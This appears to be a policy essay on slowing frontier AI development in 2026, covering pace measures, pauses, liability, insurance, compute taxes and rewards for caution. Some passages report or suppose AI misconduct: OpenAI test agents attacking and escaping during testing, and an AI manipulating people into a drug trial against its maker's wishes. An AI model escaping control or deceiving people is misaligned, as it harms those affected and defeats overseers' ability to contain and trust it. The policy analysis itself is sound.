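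At the newer rate, the nine months to November brought as much improvement as more than five years at the earlier rate (0.156 × 9/12 ≈ 0.117, and 0.117/0.022 ≈ 5.3). Stopping completely for six weeks would have reduced the improvement by about 0.018, or ten months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI could therefore have paused for six weeks and still had its fastest year by far.

The figure has weaknesses as a measure of pace. The new trend is based on less than a year of models, and loss falling seven times as fast does not mean the models improve seven times as fast at useful work. Kaplan noted that the figure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. A company could slow the first stage while speeding up the second.

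The computing power used to train a model is also an unreliable guide to whether a company has slowed down. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many with far fewer. Outsiders had often guessed higher. Anyone who watched only for larger training runs would have missed much of Anthropic's progress.

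The research group Epoch AI combines results from many public tests into a single capabilities index, which reflects both stages of training. In a comment on this index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024 and had kept roughly that pace since. The change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, which allowed it to catch up and take the lead. Neither company's rate of improvement fell afterward.

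Rankings from the autumn support the same conclusion. By three weeks after late October, the best model from each of the three leading companies scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the late-October leader had.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment also thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling as a dramatic acceleration only if automated research plausibly explains much of it. nostalgebraist doubts that it does, because progress in OpenAI's scores sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. The likelier explanation then was a new method of training models to reason, which may have produced similar gains later at Anthropic. Whether Anthropic is close to the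 point at which its promises to delay take effect depends partly on what caused the speedup.

These measures rule out a long or deep slowdown across the industry, but not short pauses, because a pause of a few weeks would hardly show in any of them. They also don't show how fast the companies would have gone without any precautions.

### What set off the pauses, and what rivals did

Every case of restraint in 2026 began with something a company found in its own models. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what it could do to other people's software. OpenAI tightened its controls in June when its models approached the top level of biological risk, and Anthropic took similar steps on biology, Constantin reported. OpenAI paused training after an attack by its own agents. No company has announced a slowdown in response to a rival's slowdown or to an open letter calling for one.

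Even in a race, a company has reason to pause when its own model is about to cause an incident, because it would suffer much of the harm itself through damaged systems, angry customers and government attention. The pauses are therefore evidence that companies respond to risks of their own making, but they provide little evidence about how companies would respond to shared risk.

One company's restraint also did not lead the others to hold back. No other company announced a matching pause when OpenAI stopped some of its training, and Anthropic's new internal models of August and September suggest that its work continued. These models do not show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, because it may have trained the August model before OpenAI announced anything, and it had its own reasons to keep going.

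Stopping briefly in 2026 does not seem to have set OpenAI back much. Astra was widely seen as a large advance when it appeared in September, and although Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranked first in November, OpenAI was close behind. If capability doubles every twelve months, as in the earlier illustration, a six-week stop leaves a company's rivals about 9% more capable than it is (2^(1.5/12) ≈ 1.09). If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same stop would leave them almost three times as capable (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8), and a company that was willing to stop in August 2026 might not be willing to do so again.

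## Would making companies pay for harm slow them down?

The companies that paused in 2026 did so after trouble with their own models, when they stood to suffer much of the damage themselves. Legal liability, the duty to compensate people you have harmed, could give them a similar reason to worry about damage to others. It works like the charge on racing in the two-company example, except that a company pays only if something goes wrong and someone can prove a claim.

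### Paying for carelessness or paying for all harm

Under negligence, an injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes applying strict liability to frontier AI, as US law already does to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

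Under negligence law, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, not whether it should have trained the model at all. Courts treat car accidents the same way, considering whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by releasing a model now, or $600 million if it first tested the model for three more months. The extra testing would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident from 10% to 4%. The expected damage would then fall from $1 billion to $400 million. The table shows the company's expected profit after any damages.

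| Legal rule | Release now | Test for three more months |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Negligence, if the extra testing is not standard practice | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Negligence, if the extra testing is standard practice | $0 | $0.6 billion |
| Strict liability | $0 | $0.2 billion |

A negligence rule slows this company only if the court already expects three more months of testing. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If every company is in a hurry, that standard may be low. Strict liability makes the company wait regardless of what its rivals do, and if the accident were likely enough, the company would not release the model at all. Weil accepts this consequence because strict liability would hold AI back only when the expected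 harm was close to the benefits.

Even perfect liability would not completely stop companies from racing. In Gan's model, companies that count all the losses but still compete for the prize run a 33% risk of catastrophe, compared with 6% under a common rule. Those losses are only the companies' own, so making them compensate the public too would slow them further. But Choi and colleagues found that competition can cause companies to release AI too early even when their joint profits are in line with the public interest.

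### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company worth $500 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm creates an expected harm of $100 billion. But the victims could collect no more than the company is worth, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Other people bear the remaining $95 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so having to pay does not fully deter it.

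Halving the risk would spare the public $50 billion in expected harm but save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company would refuse any precaution that cost more than that. A precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, without changing the 1% risk, would save the company nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. Harm on this scale has happened before. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

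Today's leading companies could pay for smaller disasters. Trout asked whether frontier companies could survive a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most any company can insure. Google and Meta clearly could. In 2025 Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive only by raising more money, but Anthropic already had more than $100 billion in hand before its share sale in November 2026.

Trout had expected the industry's main problem to be judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, but concluded that the race distorts their incentives more. Trout's intuition was that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The owners of a young company may see falling behind as the most likely way to lose it, in which case the risk of a lawsuit over a rare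 disaster adds little to their fear.

### Damages for near misses

A company might be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe, so in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make it pay for the risk beforehand through punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation. Courts would impose them when an AI system caused limited harm that could easily have been far worse.

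Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly and manipulates others into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects, for which ordinary damages would compensate them. But the deceit also shows that the system was acting against the wishes of its maker and its user, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil would add a sum to those damages for the risk of that larger disaster.

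The proposal depends on how often near misses happen. If they are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, the company in the example, with its 1% risk of catastrophe, should expect ten near misses. Courts could then charge it for the full $100 billion of expected harm by adding $10 billion to each judgment. If near misses are only ten times as common as catastrophes, the company should expect just 0.1 of them, and a court would have to charge $1 trillion for a near miss, twice what the company is worth. Weil concedes that if near misses are rare, governments may need something like the approval process for new drugs.

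The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 is a possible case. Seven months earlier, Trout had given an example of a catastrophic accident in which an AI model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The OpenAI escape did little damage, so ordinary compensation would be small. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate how much harm the same failure might have caused.

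No court has a reliable way to make that estimate, and Weil wants safety researchers to develop one. Companies might also prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model not to cheat in the situations that usually lead to lawsuits. Weil agreed that this could happen in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The answer offered there was to make damages depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Companies would also have more reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly.

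Punitive damages would first lead companies to spend more on safety, because containment and monitoring are the obvious ways to avoid an incident. They would slow capability growth only if a company could not prevent incidents while developing at its current pace. OpenAI seems to have been in that position in August, when it stopped work on Astra wherever the right controls were missing.

### Compulsory insurance

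A law could also require companies to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. They would then pay for the risk every year, even if no disaster happened. An insurer can charge risky companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that ignore its advice. But insurance creates moral hazard, the temptation to be less careful because somebody else will pay.

*Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers already sell policies designed for AI and warns of moral hazard if insurance is used alone. But insurance mostly doesn't cover catastrophes. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from disasters such as critical infrastructure failures.

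The closest precedent is nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the two layers of cover that US reactor owners carry under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from both layers at up to $15.5 billion. If that runs out, the NRC explains, Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief.

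Nuclear insurers also help keep plants safe. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the private policies, employs engineers to inspect plants and bases premiums partly on what they find. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

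Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, and would ideally set up a jointly owned insurer that also paid for safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in AI insurance.

The premium alone would hardly slow any company. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Even a $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. According to Harvard (2026), Weil planned in February 2026 to outline insurance requirements that grew with a model's dangerous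 capabilities. Such requirements would at least make those capabilities more expensive to develop, though insurers could cover only a small part of the risk.

An insurer's conditions could matter more than its premiums. If companies need insurance to operate, an insurer can make a company adopt a safeguard or delay a model by threatening to withdraw cover. If no insurer will offer a policy, the industry has to stop. Trout regards this as a failure and, if AI companies did not set up their own insurer, would have the government force insurers to cover them jointly. The proposal is therefore meant mainly to raise safety standards, not to slow capability growth.

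Insurers might also misjudge the danger. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what to look for, as with nuclear accidents, but suffer ruinous losses from disasters they never considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

Weil rejects the nuclear model's cap on what a plant owner can owe. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, and that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI system. Weil also writes that capped liability and detailed regulation together almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States. The regulation is the more likely cause, since private insurance for a single-reactor site costs only about $1.1 million a year.

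### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

The shared layer of nuclear insurance makes every reactor owner pay for a serious accident at someone else's plant. Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for AI, called shared residual liability, modeled on the funds through which US insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, set by a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

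Suppose there are five companies worth $500 billion each, and one of them runs the 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. If the disaster happens, all five lose everything, and the victims receive $2.5 trillion, a quarter of what they are owed. The company that runs the risk still expects to pay $5 billion, as it did before. But its four rivals now expect to pay $5 billion each, so together they have a $20 billion stake in its safety.

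Shared liability makes a dangerous company more careful mainly through pressure from its rivals, who know better than most regulators what to look for. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, accept outside audits, and share tools for detecting and preventing dangerous AI behavior. At present, a company gains little by developing such tools because its rivals can copy them. If a rival's accident could bankrupt the company, it would want its rivals to have the tools. The companies might also insure one another and give better terms to safer members, as many large US law firms do.

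To address moral hazard, Friedman proposes that the other companies pay only after the company that caused the disaster has nothing left. That could destroy a company just as it was about to make a breakthrough in safety, or let a less careful rival buy its technology, so Friedman also considers exceptions and lower thresholds.

The arrangement also gives competitors a reason to inspect one another's most valuable secrets. They could use safety as an excuse to hold back a newcomer or coordinate prices. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law for safety agreements, but a broad exemption would make such abuse easier. A large, careful company might also owe more than a small, reckless one if the formula weighted size too heavily.

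Shared liability could strengthen the reason to race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms join a dangerous race partly because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether they joined or not. Having to pay for that catastrophe would hurt them even more. A company that could not make its rivals more careful could not avoid this loss by staying out, so it might as well try to win. Rivals therefore need real access to one another's work and some way to punish a company that ignores them.

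If the pressure worked, it would first raise spending on monitoring and safety research. It would slow capability growth only if the companies agreed that one or all of them should go more slowly. Friedman also acknowledges that the plan would achieve little if courts rarely held the first company liable.

### A tax on computing

A tax does not depend on a lawsuit or on the company surviving a disaster. A 20% tax on the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on developing future models in the first half of 2026 would have cost it about $1.9 billion. That is 12% of its revenue for the period and far more than the insurance premium.

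The levy should slow capability growth by making companies buy less computing power. But if research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a company that cut its computing power by a fifth would slow down by only about 11%. The levy also wouldn't apply to better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the largest source of recent progress.

Slower progress is not necessarily safer, because companies also use computing for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each company's performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

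p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here A and B measure how productive a company is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The term θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If a company doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half and θ is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so more computing makes the company more dangerous and a levy makes it safer. If θ is instead one half, the factor is about 1.19, and a levy makes the company more dangerous. For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive computing improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They solved the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove the result in general.

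In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restricting resources can also backfire when there are few companies. "The answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources," Dziuda told the University of Chicago. In both models, the levy backfires because it reduces safety work too much. A government could exempt computing for safety research, but that would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety.

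### Subsidies for safety

Liability gives companies little reason to produce knowledge that all their rivals can use, so Weil supports prizes and subsidies for safety research. Subsidies would raise spending on safety but would not slow capability growth, and could speed it up. In Gan's model, rivals go faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the benefit.

A government could instead give cheaper computing to the most careful company. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to any one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm if the favored company is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, because those rivals may cut corners to keep up and its extra caution may not make up for that.

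Subsidizing a much more careful company improves safety more than subsidizing its rival does, but this result assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. That assumption doesn't fit an industry in which any company's test agents might escape.

### The law at the end of 2026

US law mostly requires proof of carelessness. Product liability is strict in name, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it has drifted toward negligence for faults in a product's design or warnings. The injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the company failed to warn adequately. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that US law also greatly limits punitive damages, so Weil's proposal would require a substantial change in the law.

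California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act recognize that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, too little to slow a company that earns billions every month. Federal legislation on frontier AI was still under discussion in November.

The European Union has gone further toward strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for harm such as injury and property damage, so a company hacked by a rival's AI agents could not. The European Commission withdrew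 a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare that liability should fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that it directly addresses the main problem, which is that companies impose risks on others without paying for them. US lawmakers may not agree with Weil. *Where We Are Headed Part II* points out that the United States has eliminated or severely limited the liability of several foundational industries for what others do with their products.

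Amodei's position is between these views. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the second pacing essay, he opposes weakening existing liability and writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But he denies that liability alone can ensure safety, and wants "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules." Anthropic has changed its emphasis since 2024, when, as Weil reported, it told California lawmakers that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm occurred.

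Amodei would hold companies responsible under a negligence standard, when they fail to take reasonable care. That standard affects a company's speed only if courts decide that going too fast is itself careless. Even strict liability would not cover some of the harm that speed can cause. The Institute for Law & AI notes that if one company's advance makes its rivals hurry and one of them causes an accident, a court could not reasonably hold the first company responsible.

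## Can companies be rewarded for caution or public benefit?

Rewarding a company for going slow can change its choice as effectively as charging it for racing, but somebody has to pay for the reward. It could come from staff and customers who prefer careful companies, from governments that buy only tested models, or from donors who pay for results such as new medicines. Most of these rewards are for a safety practice or a useful product rather than for slowness itself, so they slow a company down only if that practice or product takes extra time.

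### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because staff, customers or the public reward them. In his second pacing essay, he explained how this works in hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. When they accept a job, he asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

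Amodei names no company or practice in this passage, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, because a company that keeps losing researchers over one can adopt it. Companies are less likely to copy a practice that would set them back by months. In the two-company example, a company that goes slow loses 1 point, so its rival would do the same only if the recruits and customers it gained were worth more than that.

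### Which practices spread?

Published safety policies are the best example of a practice that spread, from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then into law in California, New York and the European Union. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's later changes to its policy but credits the company with getting its rivals to follow. Anthropic says some companies also introduced filters like its own against bioweapon requests. But several companies had made safety commitments to the White House two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, so government pressure may explain some of the spread.

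Anthropic had also hoped to build agreement about the danger, but its test results were too ambiguous for it to make a strong case to others. For example, its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to establish that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

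As the policies spread, so did promises to stop, but companies have since weakened those promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both added clauses about less careful rivals, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals did not. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. Weaker safeguards can spread too, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that this could happen suddenly if one company's lower safeguards led many others to lower theirs at the same time.

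The practices that lasted required money and effort but did little to reduce companies' leads. The race to the top has done more to spread safeguards than to slow companies down.

### Does the strategy need a leader?

This strategy gives a company a reason to stay ahead, because a leading company has more influence over recruits and rivals. Staying ahead, however, makes its rivals hurry. Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the field, and he agrees that the strategy works better for the leader. But he says it still works to some extent from behind, and he points to the revenue and lead that Anthropic has given up.

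Amodei gave an example of such a sacrifice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to put caution ahead of commercial gain, but no rival copied it, and the release of ChatGPT started the race anyway.

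Rivals also copy a leader's products, as OpenAI did when it answered Claude Code with an update to Codex. Whether the strategy helps overall depends on how much safer Anthropic has made its rivals compared with how much faster it has made them, and Amodei doesn't estimate either. His point that the strategy also works for a company that isn't in the lead weakens the case for leading. If a company in third place could still spread most of its safety practices, it could slow down somewhat without losing much of its influence on safety.

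### Governments as careful customers

A government can reward caution by refusing to buy from companies that skip safety tests. In a letter to President Trump in May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed awarding federal contracts only after a model had completed an evaluation and been approved for release. The proposal covers developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests frontier models, would develop the evaluation methods and advise the reviewers.

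OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker condition. Federal agencies would use only frontier systems that had undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and would not buy products that relied on unevaluated models for sensitive work. A company would qualify by undergoing the evaluation, whatever the result. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, so it might still lose customers over a bad result.

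Either plan needs a competent judge. The think tank Third Way says in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on developing future models about every seven hours. Better funding alone would not remove the ambiguity that Anthropic found in its own tests.

The reward also has to be large enough to matter. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Up to $100 million a year is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, too little to justify delaying an important model. A rule that also covered government contractors would matter far more, since Anthropic estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defense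 contractors would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Even then, a purchasing rule would mainly delay releases. A company could keep training its next model while it waited for approval of the last one.

### When the customer wants fewer limits

A government can also use its purchasing power to punish a company for limiting how its AI is used, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

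On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they had doubts about the relationship, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

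Some people rewarded the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. In court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. The race to the top depends on customers and employees like these. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so app downloads bring in little, and the employees' support did not stop OpenAI from taking the contract.

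In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a related designation under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

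Winning in court would not remove the commercial pressure, because the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. The California court found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical way to enforce them.

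The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic developed it. It still matters for purchasing rules because the government would be judging the safety of models it wants to use. In March, the General Services Administration, which manages much of federal purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would have overridden vendors' safety policies and licensed their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" (Baker Botts, *GSA's New AI Clause*). The agency had pulled back from that license by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

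Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that an agency's reviewers step aside if the agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. That would help in a case like Anthropic's, but it wouldn't cover an agency that is on good terms with a company and may want its new model quickly.

### Paying for a vaccine in advance

A donor can pay for a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidize a product before companies have developed it or built the factories to make it. In *Advance Market Commitments*, the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the first such commitment, which all three helped design. It was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

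In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Companies could compete for ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. The poor countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of them secured the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, which entitled each to $225 million, paid as an extra amount on the first doses it sold.

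The link to capacity was important because, if donors had only subsidized each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund. The vaccine alliance GAVI supervised the program and ran the competitions for contracts. The donors paid only for vaccines that met technical standards and were actually purchased, partly with the countries' own money, so they did not have to guess in advance which company would succeed.

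Companies have developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children have received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but they compared the pneumococcal vaccines with rotavirus vaccines, which GAVI supported without one. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had caught up as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine. This suggests that the commitment helped, though the two vaccines may have differed in other ways.

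The precedent is weaker for medicines that nobody has discovered yet. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and vaccines suited to poor countries were in late trials, so the commitment mainly encouraged companies to build factories. A commitment to buy a medicine that AI had yet to help discover would also have to encourage research. Kremer and colleagues think more distant goals could bring greater benefits, but politicians may prefer projects that succeed while they are in office.

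### Prizes and tax credits for safety

Donors could also use prizes to pay for safety research. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works best when nobody can predict who will solve a problem but it is easy to check whether someone has. That makes prizes a poor fit for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A panel of experts could award billions of dollars once it agreed that somebody had solved alignment, but researchers might learn to impress the panel instead. Contestants may also find ways to pass a badly chosen technical test without solving the problem.

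Delaney is more optimistic about hardware. Donors could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data center run models but not train them. Engineers could test whether the devices worked, and outsiders could use them to help check that companies were keeping to a slowdown. Another contest could reward using a weak model to build a supervisor that catches malicious actions by a stronger one. Delaney would limit some prizes to researchers outside the frontier companies, because cash motivates them more. These prizes may produce useful safety tools but are unlikely to change the companies' pace.

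A tax credit would reward spending on safety research, whether or not the research succeeds. With a 20% credit, a company that spent $1 billion on safety research would owe $200 million less in tax. A company without taxable profits would gain nothing that year unless the government paid the credit in cash. The tax authority would have to judge what counts as safety research, and companies could relabel other work to qualify, as they could under a computing tax that exempted safety work. The US already offers a tax credit for research in general, so a safety credit would have to be more generous to favor safety over capabilities. Like other subsidies for safety work, the credit might not slow a company down and could even speed it up.

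### Rewards compared with penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare rewards and penalties in an AI race. Two teams compete for a large prize, which they split if they tie. A safe team advances at speed 1 and an unsafe team at a higher speed, s. If an unsafe team wins, it has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

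Suppose s is 1.5. Two unsafe teams earn the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe teams, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do better than two safe teams if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which is true when p is below about 33%.

But an unsafe team also beats any safe one. It gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two cases, the unsafe team wins three times as much, before counting its speed (1.5) and risk (p). Safety therefore spreads only if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which requires a risk above 78%.

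| Risk for an unsafe winner | Better for both teams | What teams do without incentives | Effect of penalties | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Mostly unsafe | Can suppress worthwhile risks | No harm |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Mostly unsafe | Usually reduce unsafe work at least as much as rewards | Help if they add more speed than they cost |
| Above 78% | Safe | Mostly safe | Little change | Little change |

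In this model, the incentives come from other teams. A safe team can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for example by refusing to collaborate, or to speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Penalties can help even if they slow both teams equally, because the safe team was going to lose to the unsafe one anyway.

Rewards have to be more efficient. If a safe team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, the condition in the paper implies that rewarding can compete with unsafe work at risks above 44%, instead of 78%. In a simulation with these numbers and a 75% risk, rewards reduced unsafe work more than penalties did. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be stronger when it is clearly high.

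This conclusion assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If unsafe teams also endangered everyone else, unsafe work would be worthwhile less often, so penalties would be less likely to suppress useful work.

The reward in this model is also extra speed. In the example, two teams that reward each other advance at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, while unsafe teams advance at 1.5. The rewards make careful teams race faster, which does little to help anyone who wants more time for safety research. A government could give money instead, but a company might spend it on computing power.

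The model also does not test the race to the top. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models of AI races for mostly assuming that the winner takes everything and for leaving out users, institutions and social pressure. Amodei expects those forces to reward careful companies.

### Do rewards for useful AI speed up the frontier?

A reward for a new medicine also encourages companies to build stronger models if those models make the discovery more likely. Suppose donors offer $1.5 billion, as they did for the pneumococcal vaccine, and a company thinks it has a 30% chance of winning the money with its present model and a 50% chance with its next one. The offer makes the next model worth $300 million more to the company (0.2 × $1.5 billion). That is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on developing future models in the first half of 2026, so it would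 hardly change the company's pace. A $45 billion fund would add $9 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent in those six months.

The effect depends on what is delaying the medicine. If the main obstacle is slow clinical trials or a shortage of factories, a stronger model might raise the company's chance of success only from 30% to 32%. The $1.5 billion fund would then make the next model worth $30 million more. Rewards for making and distributing something that already works, as in the pneumococcal program, should therefore speed up frontier AI development less than rewards for new discoveries. Donors could pay only for results that companies achieved with models released before a set date. That would remove the fund's incentive to build stronger models, but it would exclude any cure that needed one.

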